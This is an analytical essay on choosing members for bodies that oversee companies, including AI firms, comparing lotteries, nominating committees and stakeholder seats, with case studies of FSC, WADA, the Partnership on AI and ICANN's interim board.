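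Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, use records of past dropouts to choose substitutes who are likely to keep a panel representative. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies bodies that draw one panel after another, where a group too small to deserve a seat on every panel can have a fair share of seats over several.

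Perhaps the most serious objection is that a convener can accept a fair draw and still control the result by setting a harmless question. A company could ask a representative assembly how its complaints form should look and never mention its products. East Belgium lets the council choose the topic, after considering proposals from at least two of its own members, from parties in parliament, from the government and from citizens. The assembly then words the question itself. The founding document should likewise let overseers drawn by lot open an investigation without the company's consent. Selectors drawn by lot need less freedom because their only question is whom to appoint, although the convener can still influence the answer through the job description.

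### Assemblies on artificial intelligence

Organisers have begun to draw people by lot to consider questions about AI, but so far only to give advice. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents met in Brussels to discuss the future of AI in Europe (Democracy Technologies, 2024). Their views were not binding.

In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university, convened an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. The Center says the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, which made it harder for the organisers to favour people they knew. The Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the assembly's 20 proposals, which centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, as a "compass for policymakers and civil society alike". But a university has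 no power over AI companies or lawmakers, so it could not promise that anyone would act on the proposals.

Others want governments to convene citizens' assemblies. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on those subjects, among 85 recommendations in its first interim report. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that urged the British government to set up a standing assembly. Both are only recommendations, and neither would by itself give an assembly power over a company.

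It is also unclear which AI questions such a group should decide. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that support for public deliberation in general doesn't answer this, and that organisers have to consider which questions assemblies are particularly well suited to. An assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to judging whether a company's test results are sound. A company or government that wanted the assembly to have real influence could at least commit beforehand to reply publicly by a fixed date and give reasons for every recommendation it rejects.

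## Giving seats to stakeholder groups

A company or government may ignore a panel chosen by lot, even if it accepts that the draw was fair, because no member represents it. Stakeholder appointment is meant to prevent this. The founder names the groups whose acceptance the body needs and lets each fill some of the seats.

### From a list of groups to a voting rule

The founder first decides which groups get seats. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, can help founders notice a missing group but is not enough to produce the full list. So in practice they tend to start with the groups that could make the body fail by refusing to deal with it. This includes companies, which can withhold their files, but leaves out people who bear the risks and have nothing to withhold. A founder needs to give seats to some of both.

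Each group also needs a way to choose who speaks for it. An industry often has a trade association that can name representatives quickly. Civil society has thousands of organisations and no common office, and if the convener picks its representatives, the group is represented in name only. The founder can let registered organisations elect them, but then needs an entry rule that keeps out friendly groups set up by the company.

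The number of seats per group matters mainly in combination with the majority required. Before fixing either, the founder should decide how free members are to use their own judgment. Delegates vote as their group instructs and can commit it to a bargain, so they suit the writing of rules that the groups are meant to commit to. Members who use their own judgment can change sides after seeing the evidence, which makes them better suited to deciding whether a company has broken the rules, though their group may then disown the result. If a group can recall its member in mid-term, that member is in practice a delegate, even if the charter says otherwise.

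Suppose a body has twelve seats, four each for companies, workers and civil society. The choice of majority changes who has power over whom:

| Rule for passing a decision | Can two united groups overrule the third? | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes | Yes, with a vote to spare | Six |
| Seven votes, with at least one from each group | No, they need one of its votes | Four, if they are a whole group |
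| Nine votes | No, they need one of its votes | Four, from any groups |
| Three of the four votes in every group | No, they need three of its votes | Two, from the same group |

If a measure needs seven votes, workers and civil society can impose anything on the companies, which then have little reason to join. If it needs a majority within each group, every group has a veto, and two company members can stop a measure that the other ten support. The two middle rules seem better for most purposes, because a group can block a measure only if all its members oppose it.

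Deadlock also favours the company, which carries on as before when the body cannot reach a decision. A founder can reduce this advantage by setting different thresholds for different acts. Opening an investigation might take five votes, so that a group voting together needs only one more, while changing the charter might take nine. An independent chair could break ties, but someone would have to choose the chair.

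### How the Forest Stewardship Council divided its votes

In the late 1980s, shops sold tropical timber under "sustainable" labels that nobody checked, and some environmental groups called for boycotts. Traders, foresters and campaigners wanted a label that buyers could trust, but no treaty or law gave anyone the right to run one. They founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for forest management and approves the firms that inspect forests against them. Its first executive director described the process in detail in *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005).

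In March 1992, 43 people met in Washington and elected an interim board of seven. They were already arguing about whether people with commercial interests should take part. After consultations in eleven countries, the organisers called a founding assembly in Toronto for October 1993. They feared that an open meeting would be dominated by those who could afford to come, so they invited 134 people, chosen to balance regions and interests, and gave organisations from the tropics priority for travel money.

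Some participants protested as soon as the meeting began. They did not want to share decisions with businesses that cut or sold timber, including the retailer B&Q, whose representative sat on the interim board. The chair allowed breaks so that the factions could meet separately, and the number of protesters fell. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea, for example, found that they did not oppose all logging in tropical forests. The remaining protesters abstained but did not leave.

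The interim board had recommended a foundation without members, partly because a lawyer had warned that large assemblies would be slow and expensive and might upset the balance of interests. But many participants did not trust a board that would choose its own successors, and the interim board realised they would not approve an organisation in which they would have no say. When the vote came, the whole interim board stood up in favour of a membership body.

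The assembly fixed each group's share of the vote regardless of its size, so that no interest could take over by recruiting members. The economic chamber got 25% and a joint social and environmental chamber 75%, with each chamber's share split between richer and poorer countries. In 1994 the statutes were put to a postal-style ballot of everyone who had attended, except government participants, and a large majority approved them. The interim board had therefore chosen the people who ratified its work, although those people had shown in Toronto that they would not simply accept its plans.

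The shares later became more equal. According to FSC's *Governance*, the economic, social and environmental chambers each hold a third of the vote, divided equally between North and South. The rules for the 2025 assembly (FSC (2025)) set three conditions for a decision:

- Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part.
- A simple majority in each chamber votes in favour.
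- Two-thirds of the total vote, leaving out abstentions, is in favour.

If one chamber only just approves a motion, the other two must average about 75% support to reach two-thirds overall. The northern or southern half of any chamber holds only a sixth of the total vote, but if everyone votes, it can block a motion by voting unanimously against it.

FSC still makes decisions despite these vetoes. Of 42 motions in 2025, 16 passed, 20 failed and 6 never came to a vote (Robinson 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). FSC has also grown to 1,167 members and over 160 million hectares of certified forest in 83 countries, according to its *Looking back at our history*. This growth shows that many forest owners accept the scheme, but not that it protects forests.

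Synnott credits the membership structure with much of this success because it gave FSC the support of organisations from almost every part of the forestry debate. He helped to build it, so he is not neutral, but he also reports that the first general assembly, in 1996, nearly collapsed. Consultants designing the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar label for fish, watched that meeting and recommended that it have no members.

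### Who left, and who could not get in

Greenpeace International, a founding member of FSC, gave up its membership in 2018. Greenpeace International (2018) said it no longer trusted FSC alone to guarantee enough protection, particularly in countries with weak governance, and wanted FSC to publish maps of the forests that supply certified wood. It still encouraged companies that needed new fibre to buy fully FSC-certified wood. FSC (2018) replied that Greenpeace would remain a member in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. The complaint was mainly about enforcement, so the departure isn't by itself evidence against the way FSC divides votes.

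In October 2021, 33 organisations, some of them members, wrote to the board of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to say that industry was drowning out environmental voices (Earthsight, *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC*, 2021). They noted that Fern, an early supporter, had left. FSC's environmental chamber can veto any motion, but these groups wanted stricter rules, which the economic chamber can also veto. Synnott adds that members influenced most early decisions through consultations, working groups and lobbying, with few formal votes. An equal share of the vote does little in such decisions for a group that cannot pay people to attend.

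When critics leave, their chamber keeps its third of the vote and the remaining members share it. The environmental chamber may then become easier for industry to work with.

The letter also objected that certification firms, which forest companies pay for inspections, vote on the standards used in those inspections. Robinson, who runs one of these firms, confirms that its staff voted at the 2025 assembly.

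The original choice of groups has proved hard to change. At the same assembly, members could propose a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed an exception to the ban on submitting new motions that week, for this motion only. The proposal for a fourth chamber appears in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025), but not among the successful motions that FSC (2025) listed after the meeting. With four equally weighted chambers, each existing chamber's share of the vote would fall from a third to a quarter, and all three would have to agree to that. A founder should therefore include in the rules a date for reviewing the list of groups and give the review to someone who holds no seat.

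### Half sport, half government

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) began with two stakeholder groups. In July 1998, days before the Tour de France, French customs officers found a large supply of drugs in a team car. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then called a conference in Lausanne for the following February. The IOC was in a weak position because a bribery scandal over the Salt Lake City games had just broken, and several governments objected to an agency under its control.

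In the *Lausanne Declaration on Doping in Sport* (1999), delegates to the World Conference on Doping in Sport agreed on an independent agency. The IOC would convene a working group of sports bodies, athletes and governments to design it, and the Olympic Movement would provide $25 million. But the IOC had limited the agency's power before it had any members, because the sports bodies kept the right to apply doping rules to their own athletes, including exclusive responsibility for first decisions.

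According to ITA (2021), a testing agency, WADA was founded on 10 November 1999 as a Swiss foundation, with sport and public authorities equally represented. Each side could appoint up to 16 board members for three-year terms, and the board could add others by consensus if the two sides stayed balanced (The Independent's *IOC establishes world anti-doping agency*). Dick Pound, a vice-president of the IOC, was nominated to lead it. Athletes, whose careers depended on the tests, were not a separate side, and the declaration counted them as part of the Olympic Movement.

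An equal split stops either side from dictating to the other, and it assumes that each will watch the other. The Russian doping scandal exposed the flaw in that assumption, because Russia's government had helped to run the doping. Both halves of the board therefore represented organisations that WADA might have to investigate. Participants at a later summit in Washington called for reform and cited athletes' widespread disillusionment with how the crisis had been handled (USADA's *The Washington Anti-Doping Summit Declaration*).

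In November 2018, WADA's board approved a first set of reforms, including a nominations committee to vet candidates for senior posts. A search firm, Korn Ferry, found and vetted the committee's members, and WADA's executive committee approved them (WADA (2019)), so the existing leadership still had final approval over who would do the vetting. In November 2021, the board added an independent ethics board and two seats on the executive committee, one for an athlete representative and one for an independent member (Sports Integrity Initiative's *WADA Foundation Board unanimously approves further governance reforms* (2021)). A wider group of athletes also gained a say in choosing the athletes' council. Several athlete groups dismissed the changes as little more than cosmetic (WTOP's *WADA approves reforms, athlete groups say they're not enough* (2021)).

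Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations* reports that the board later grew from 38 members to 42. Athletes and national anti-doping agencies each got two of the new seats, but sport and governments kept most of the votes. Adding independent members is easier than taking seats from the groups that founded the body, because those groups have to approve the change.

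Seats did not secure lasting consent either. The United States has left $11.4 million in dues to WADA unpaid since 2023 (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026). That is about a fifth of WADA's 2027 budget. Russia has not paid its dues either, and the missing money threatens research and other programmes (Mile. A Minute., *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026). A founder who relies on stakeholders for money should collect several years' worth at the start, so that no group can gain extra influence by withholding payment.

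### The Partnership on AI

Civil society can also hold seats on a body that decides very little. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice in AI. The companies promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members, and the first non-corporate members included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. Dozens of universities and campaign groups became partners.

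The partnership could only publish research and recommendations, and each company still decided for itself what to build and sell. Outvoting the companies on the board would therefore not have changed any product, even though the arrangement looks generous by the twelve-seat test.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020, writing that it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and Amazon had been selling facial recognition to the police until that June. The partnership carried on without Access Now. A group's departure hurts a company only if the company needs that group's approval, and these companies didn't need Access Now's.

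Some members may have found the discussions useful, and one resignation cannot show that the partnership had no influence. Still, a group offered seats should ask which company decisions the body can change, because if there are none, the group is lending its name to an advisory forum.

### What consent is worth

The main argument for stakeholder seats is that people comply more readily with rules they helped to make. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) offers some evidence for this. Forest companies can leave whenever they like, and many have stayed under rules that environmental groups can veto. But companies also stay because large retailers want certified wood, so the seats are only part of the reason.

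The main drawback is that the organisations being overseen help choose who oversees them. This is easier to accept when the body oversees many rivals, because each has a reason to want the others held to the rules. If the body oversees only one company, it has no rivals' appointees on it, and the company's own appointees would be judging the company that chose them in every case.

One remedy is to have stakeholders, including the company, negotiate the standards and approve the budget, while a panel with no company appointees investigates and decides cases. If the company must have votes on the main body, it should have too few to block a decision alone. In the twelve-seat example with nine votes needed, cutting the company's seats from four to three would let the other nine members pass a decision if they all agreed.

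### Seats for people who have no organisation

The groups that wrote to FSC in 2021 told its board that it was accountable to consumers, ordinary citizens and future generations as well as to its members. The first three cannot easily send delegates. For scattered living people, such as a product's users, a founder can fill the seats by drawing lots among them. The people chosen will share the situation of those they represent and owe nothing to a campaign group, but they will need staff to argue effectively against full-time lobbyists.

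Future people cannot take part in a draw, so somebody has to act for them without their permission. Courts appoint guardians for children who cannot instruct a lawyer, and a few countries have created similar offices for future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, and public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations.

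The short lives of the first two offices point to a weakness in the idea, since future people cannot vote against politicians who abolish the seat that represents them. They also cannot complain that the guardian has misread their interests, and a guardian might pass off personal opinions as theirs. It therefore seems safer to give the guardian strong procedural powers than a deciding vote. The guardian could demand documents, delay an irreversible decision for a fixed period and require the body to publish its reasons. A court or a scientific academy could appoint the guardian, and the charter should make the post as hard to abolish as any other seat.

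## Comparing and combining the methods

A founder can combine methods, for example by drawing selectors by lot, having them run an open search, and reserving two seats for groups that bear the risks. A combination is worth the trouble only if the methods have different weaknesses and no single outsider can exploit them all.

### The four methods side by side

These ratings are rough judgements based on bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the accounting trustees and the Forest Stewardship Council.

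| | Members choose successors | Nominating committee | Drawing by lot | Stakeholder seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for later vacancies, because members can vote at once; no help with the first members | Moderate, because the founder must find selectors before they can search | Moderate, because invitations and briefings take months | Slow, because groups must first agree who gets seats |
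| Expertise | High, because members know which skills they lack | High, because selectors can look for particular skills | Low, unless the founder restricts the pool to qualified people | Mixed, because groups know their own field but may send loyalists |
| Public acceptance | Low, because outsiders have no say | Moderate, because it depends on the selectors' reputation | Fairly high, because people can check the draw | High among groups with seats, low among the rest |
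| Resistance to capture | Low once one side has a majority, because it can replace dissenters with allies | Moderate, because there are few selectors to influence but they can soon leave | High during the draw, lower afterwards because staff can steer novices | Moderate, because rival groups watch one another but may include the company |
| Cost | Low, because there is little to organise | Moderate, because searches and interviews need staff | High, because organisers must recruit, pay and brief many people | High, because poorer groups need money to take part |

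Combining two methods can improve some of these ratings. For example, the IETF draws its nominating committee by lot, which makes the selectors hard to predict but still lets them look for people with particular skills.

### An illustration of how splitting appointments changes the risk

Suppose a body has five members and decides by simple majority. A captured appointer always chooses a captured member, and other appointers never do. The probabilities in this model are invented, because nobody can measure an appointer's real risk of capture.

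If one appointer with a 20% risk of being captured fills every seat, the body also has a 20% risk of being captured. If five appointers fill one seat each, and each has an independent 20% risk, at least three must be captured for the body to have a captured majority. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three appointers out of five. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 6%.

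But the appointers may all depend on the same donor or use the same search firm. Suppose a single shock, with a 10% chance of happening, would capture all five and accounts for half of each appointer's 20% risk. If the shock doesn't happen, each appointer still has a separate risk of about 11%, and the chance that a majority is captured is about 1%. The body's overall risk is therefore about 11%.

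| Risk for each appointer | One appointer fills all seats | Five appointers, one seat each | Nine appointers, one seat each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, all separate | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 20%, half from a shared shock | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 60%, all separate | 60% | 68% | 73% |

If a shared shock can affect all the appointers, going from five to nine hardly reduces the risk, because it can't fall below 10%. Replacing an appointer that depends on the same donor as the others would help more.

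In the bottom row, dividing the power makes matters worse. By the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Likewise, if each independent appointer is more likely than not to be captured, a majority is more likely to be captured than one appointer.

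The voting rule also matters. If the body needs four of its five votes to open an investigation, two captured members can block it. With five independent 20% risks, the chance that at least two members are captured is about 26%, which is higher than the risk with a single appointer.

Adding stages to the appointment can also increase the risk of capture. Suppose a convener chooses a committee, the committee chooses the members, and capture at either stage is enough to spoil the result. With an independent 20% risk at each stage, the total risk is 36%. If the second stage instead checks the first and can reject bad candidates, a bad candidate gets through only if both stages are captured, which has a 4% chance. But a captured checker could also reject good candidates, so the number of rejections needs a limit.

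### Do written protections make a body independent?

Written protections, such as fixed terms and limits on removal, are supposed to lower the risk of capture. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested this on 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they estimated it by combining how often an agency's head changed with how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government.

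Regulators with stronger written protections were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in written protections went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. The rule of law, roughly how far people and officials respect the law, had an effect about twice as large. To make Greece's financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator some of the strongest protections in the sample.

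Even this modest result is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the effect appears only after adjusting for other differences between countries. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant. An agency's head may also stay for years because they never annoy a minister, but Hanretty and Koop found little sign of this among the 26 heads who had served at least twelve years.

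A founder cannot learn from the study whether a committee chooses better regulators than a minister does, because its index leaves out who makes the appointment. *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence* (Hanretty and Koop, 2011), which covers 175 agencies worldwide, had already questioned the usual practice of counting the appointment method as a measure of independence, because the method did not fit with the other protections. That objection leaves open whether the appointment method affects how a regulator behaves.

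Independence may also improve a regulator's work. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. Formal accountability to politicians did not have that effect.

Central banks provide a longer record. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored 16 features of central bank law in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It found almost no correlation between these scores and how often each bank changed its governor. Argentina's law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about one year on average.

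In industrial countries, greater legal independence of the central bank was associated with lower inflation. Limits on lending to the government accounted for this result, while the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal didn't contribute significantly. In developing countries, legal independence didn't predict inflation, but frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation.

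High turnover of central bank governors may be partly a result of inflation, since a government can blame the governor for rising prices. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover and inflation each predicted the other a decade later. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), which covers 137 countries, concludes that turnover is a poor measure of independence for this reason. Low turnover can also mislead. Among the industrial countries in the 1992 study, Iceland had both the lowest turnover and the highest inflation.

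### How appointers get around the protections

If the law stops politicians from giving a regulator orders or dismissing its head, they have more reason to appoint somebody who already agrees with them. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries. It found that 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party in the fifth of cases with the weakest formal independence, compared with 35% in the fifth with the strongest. The pattern remained after adjusting for the agency's size and age, the type of post, and differences between countries.

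A party member may still decide independently, so these figures do not measure obedience. In a related analysis, Ennser-Jedenastik found that high formal independence also protected agency heads with ties to opposition parties from early removal. A strong charter may therefore make initial appointments more political but help unwelcome members stay in office.

In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They judged each governor's closeness to the government from biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Governors did not become more independent as the laws on central bank independence grew stronger. Where a bank could set monetary policy itself, reforms meant to protect the governor were associated with more political appointments. This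 association was weaker in countries trying to join the European Union or in an International Monetary Fund programme.

Inflation was also lower under more independent governors, but Ioannidou and colleagues don't claim that political appointees caused the difference. Governments may choose allies because inflation and debt are already problems.

Research on courts helps explain why a single protection may do little. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared written protections with the actual independence of judges in a larger data set than earlier studies had used. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. This may be because, when only one of these processes is protected, a president can still use the other to influence the courts, either by appointing loyal judges or by threatening to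 dismiss sitting ones.

The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. The wider research is less encouraging. *Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* summarises studies that found a weak positive relationship between written and actual judicial independence, others that found a weak negative one, and Melton and Ginsburg's result that most written protections had no relationship with actual independence. Melton and Ginsburg's work gives founders good reason to protect selection and removal together, but little reason to expect this to be enough.

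### What carries over to a body without a state behind it

All these studies concern bodies that a state created and whose protections courts can often enforce. That may be why the rule of law mattered so much for the regulators. A private charter offers much less protection unless someone other than the company can sue over a breach.

The research on regulators is also mainly about pressure from politicians. Hanretty and Koop deliberately left out pressure from the companies being regulated. They discuss the political scientist Martino Maggetti's suggestion that an agency close to those companies may find it easier to resist ministers. A regulator could therefore score well on their measure and still be captured by industry, which is the greater danger for a body that oversees a company.

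Central banks are a closer parallel. A government that appoints a central bank governor is choosing someone who may refuse to finance its spending, just as a company that appoints its own overseers is choosing people who may block its plans. In central bank law, limits on lending to the government were the provisions associated with lower inflation. This suggests that a company's charter should name the acts that need the overseers' consent, such as releasing a product that failed a safety test, because a promise to respect their independence would be much easier to evade.

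Companies probably tend to appoint allies too, because the tendency depends only on the appointer wanting influence. It could be stronger in a company, which has no opposition party to object to its choices. The tendency is milder in countries with European Union or International Monetary Fund commitments, which suggests looking for an outside party whose approval the company needs, such as a major customer or insurer.

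The effect sizes do not apply to a new private body, because it has no long record of departures to compare with a regulator's and nobody has run the same tests on hundreds of such bodies.

### Ireland's convention of citizens and politicians

In the 2000s, British Columbia and Ontario asked citizens' assemblies to propose new electoral systems and kept politicians out. Voters then decided on the proposals in referendums, but the major parties stayed silent during the campaigns, which struggled to interest voters. The parties had taken no part in the proposals and could let them fail without arguing against them.

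Ireland tried a different mixture for its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014. The convention had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair who had led a charity, according to *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019). A market research company selected the citizens to reflect the population's sex, age, region, education and social class. The parties chose their own members. Fine Gael's whip selected from volunteers, while Labour's members of parliament held a vote.

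To keep the politicians from dominating, the organisers put citizens and politicians together at tables of eight, changed the groups between meetings and used trained facilitators to give everyone a chance to speak. The members also agreed to vote by secret ballot, so party managers could not check whether their politicians had followed instructions.

Farrell and colleagues found no evidence of domination in interviews, surveys or records of the table discussions. The politicians leaned slightly more liberal than the citizens, but this seems to have had little effect on most recommendations. They did appear to influence the convention's position on electoral reform, a subject that directly affected their careers. A founder should be more cautious about mixed membership when some members would judge rules that apply to themselves.

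A British experiment in 2015 gave a less favourable result. Researchers ran a citizens-only assembly in one city and an assembly that included politicians in another. Citizens in the mixed group were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. Each assembly lasted only two weekends, and because there was only one of each kind, differences between the cities or the participants could explain the result. Still, the experiment suggests that Ireland's outcome depended partly on how the organisers ran the meetings.

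The Irish parliament debated the convention's recommendations, and three of them led to referendums, according to Farrell and colleagues. In one of them, in 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage. Including politicians in the convention may have helped, because some of the people who had to act on the recommendations had heard the arguments behind them.

Including politicians may not have been essential, however. Ireland's next assembly, which began in 2016, had 99 citizens and a former Supreme Court judge as its chair, and left politicians out for the contentious topic of abortion (Suiter, 2018, *Symposium*). *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* recounts how its recommendations led to the 2018 referendum that legalised abortion. But Irish politicians had already seen the method work in the first assembly, so the second might have had a harder time if it had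 come first.

The nearest equivalent for a company would be to give managers a minority of seats on a temporary group that designs the oversight body. The managers could explain what is practical and might become more willing to accept the result, but they should have no seats on the oversight body itself.

### Judicial appointment commissions

Many countries use commissions to limit politicians' control over who becomes a judge. These commissions show how to combine selectors from different sources, although they choose people for an established court whose powers the law already defines.

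Missouri adopted its system for choosing judges in 1940, after years of party influence over the courts. For the state's higher courts, a commission of seven sends the governor three names for each vacancy. Lawyers elect three of the commissioners, the governor appoints three people who are not lawyers, and the seventh is a Supreme Court judge. If the governor doesn't choose within 60 days, the commission makes the appointment. Voters later decide whether the judge stays.

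This deadline prevents a governor from blocking all three candidates by doing nothing. But lawyers and the judge hold four of the seven seats, so the legal profession could control the list even if the governor's three appointees disagreed. A company's overseers would face the same problem if most of the people choosing them came from the company's industry.

England and Wales began using a commission to select judges in 2006. Before then, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, had great influence over appointments and relied heavily on senior judges' private opinions. The commission has fifteen members. Its chair is neither a judge nor a lawyer, and neither judges nor lay members have a majority. It recommends one person for each senior vacancy it handles. The Lord Chancellor can reject one recommendation and ask the commission to reconsider another, giving written reasons, but has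 no further veto.

Poland shows how a government can gain control of such a commission without abolishing it. The constitution reserves 15 of the 25 seats on the National Council of the Judiciary for judges but does not clearly specify who chooses them. Other judges chose them until a 2017 law gave that power to the lower house of parliament, where the governing party had a majority. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that the council was no longer sufficiently independent of the legislature and the executive. A founder should therefore specify in the charter who chooses each selector, as well as which group the selector must come from.

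Party influence can also appear without a change in the law. Forum and Hesstvedt (2026) found that 25% of members of government expert commissions had party ties, even in a setting with a strong tradition of merit-based appointment. These members were more likely to belong to the side that appointed them than to its opponents.

### Matching the mixture to the likeliest source of capture

A founder can use the following procedure before choosing the selectors.

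1. **Identify who would gain most from a weak or biased body.** For each party, ask what it could offer members or threaten them with. The company may be the obvious suspect, but a government could want to use the body against a critic, and a profession could want to protect its own methods.
2. **Trace each appointer's money, employer and route into office.** If two appointers depend on the same party, treat them as one when judging the risk, because they may be captured together.
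3. **Choose a mixture that the likeliest source would find hard to influence.** The table gives starting points.

| Likeliest source of capture | Mixture to consider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company being overseen | Draw selectors by lot from qualified people without ties to the company, then let them run an open search | The company cannot cultivate the selectors in advance |
| The government of the day | Let a court, a scientific academy and a civic group each appoint some members | One election cannot replace all the appointers |
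| A profession or industry | Combine an expert committee with seats for people who bear the risks | Experts may share assumptions that outsiders would question |
| A faction among sitting members | Let an outside committee fill a fixed share of vacancies | The majority cannot replace every departing dissenter with an ally |

4. **Check how many captured appointers it would take to control the body or stop it from acting.** If one could do either, change the number of seats or the votes needed. Give every appointer a deadline and name a substitute who will fill the seat if it passes.
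5. **Protect selection and removal together.** The party that poses the greatest risk should not choose a majority or be able to dismiss members for their decisions.
6. **Ask somebody outside the founding group to attack the plan.** That person should look for the cheapest way to get three friendly members onto a body of five, including by changing the charter or influencing the draw. The founder should fix that route before naming anyone.

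If every available appointer seems more likely than not to be captured, splitting the seats among them will increase the risk that the oversight body is captured. The founder should then look for a single appointer who is more trustworthy, even if this concentrates power, or delay the permanent appointments until a court, legislature or other outside institution agrees to take part.

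## Handing over from an interim body

A founder who delays the permanent appointments still needs somebody to do the work. A new organisation cannot hire staff or sign contracts without directors, and the groups that will choose its members may not exist yet. The usual solution is an interim body, which sets the rules and then hands over to members chosen through the regular process. People may accept interim members they had no part in choosing if they expect them to leave soon.

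Interim members may stay too long because they also write the rules on when they leave and who replaces them. Even well-meaning members may overstay, because a new organisation always looks too fragile for a change of leadership. The committee running the Howard Hughes Medical Institute tried to become permanent by abolishing the office above it. The Forest Stewardship Council's interim board instead gave power to a membership, but the board needed approval from a founding assembly that distrusted it. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, had no such assembly.

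### ICANN's first directors

Until 1998 the engineer Jon Postel ran much of the internet's system of names and numbers from the University of Southern California, under a US government contract. People took their disputes to him and mostly accepted his answers. As the internet became a global business, this arrangement looked too informal and too American. In a June 1998 policy statement, the Commerce Department called for a private nonprofit to take over (Federal Register, 1998). An interim board would serve for a fixed period and set up elections for a permanent one. The department expected the interim directors to stay off the permanent board for some time afterwards.

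The statement did not settle who would choose the interim directors, and Postel chose them privately. His lawyer, Joe Sims, said they had asked ten people and nine had agreed, according to *ICANN Meeting No 'Lovefest'* (1998). Sims also said that the European Commission and others had pressed Postel to pick certain people. Postel died that October, and nine days later his nominees met and constituted themselves as the board, with the technology writer and investor Esther Dyson as chair.

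Dyson described the directors as "deliberately not representative of any particular constituency" in a letter published by NTIA (1998), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Choosing such directors kept the opposing factions off the board but left the directors with no group to vouch for them.

About 300 people came to the board's first public meeting, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and many wanted to know where the directors had come from. One complained that the board had "sprung as a virgin birth from some unknown entity". Dyson largely agreed. In the Berkman Center's *ICANN Public Meeting Transcript* (1998), she says ICANN was about to get its authority from the US government but would have to get its legitimacy from a much broader population. She had learned of her selection through an email from Sims, whom she had never heard of, and had suspected a hoax.

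ICANN's interim directors started with the government's recognition and the backing of Jon Postel, a respected man who had chosen them but could no longer defend his choice. People had accepted Postel's decisions because they trusted him personally. ICANN had lost that trust, and the promised elections were supposed to replace it.

### A promise that the board could amend

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998) required the nine interim directors to leave by 30 September 1999, or a year later if two-thirds of the board agreed, and barred them from returning for two years. Internet users and organisations would elect their nine successors. The rest of the nineteen-member board would be the president and nine directors from three technical and commercial groups, called supporting organisations.

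But two-thirds of the board could also rewrite the bylaws without anyone else's consent. In the letter, Dyson acknowledged that some people feared the directors would delete the elections, and replied, "We commit that this will not happen." Another weakness was that directors whose terms had ended stayed in office until somebody qualified to replace them, so they would keep their seats if the board failed to organise an election.

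In August 1999 the board extended the interim terms to the last date the bylaws allowed. In November it favoured letting users elect only a council, which would then choose the directors. After strong objections at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, the board agreed to direct elections, but for five seats instead of nine.

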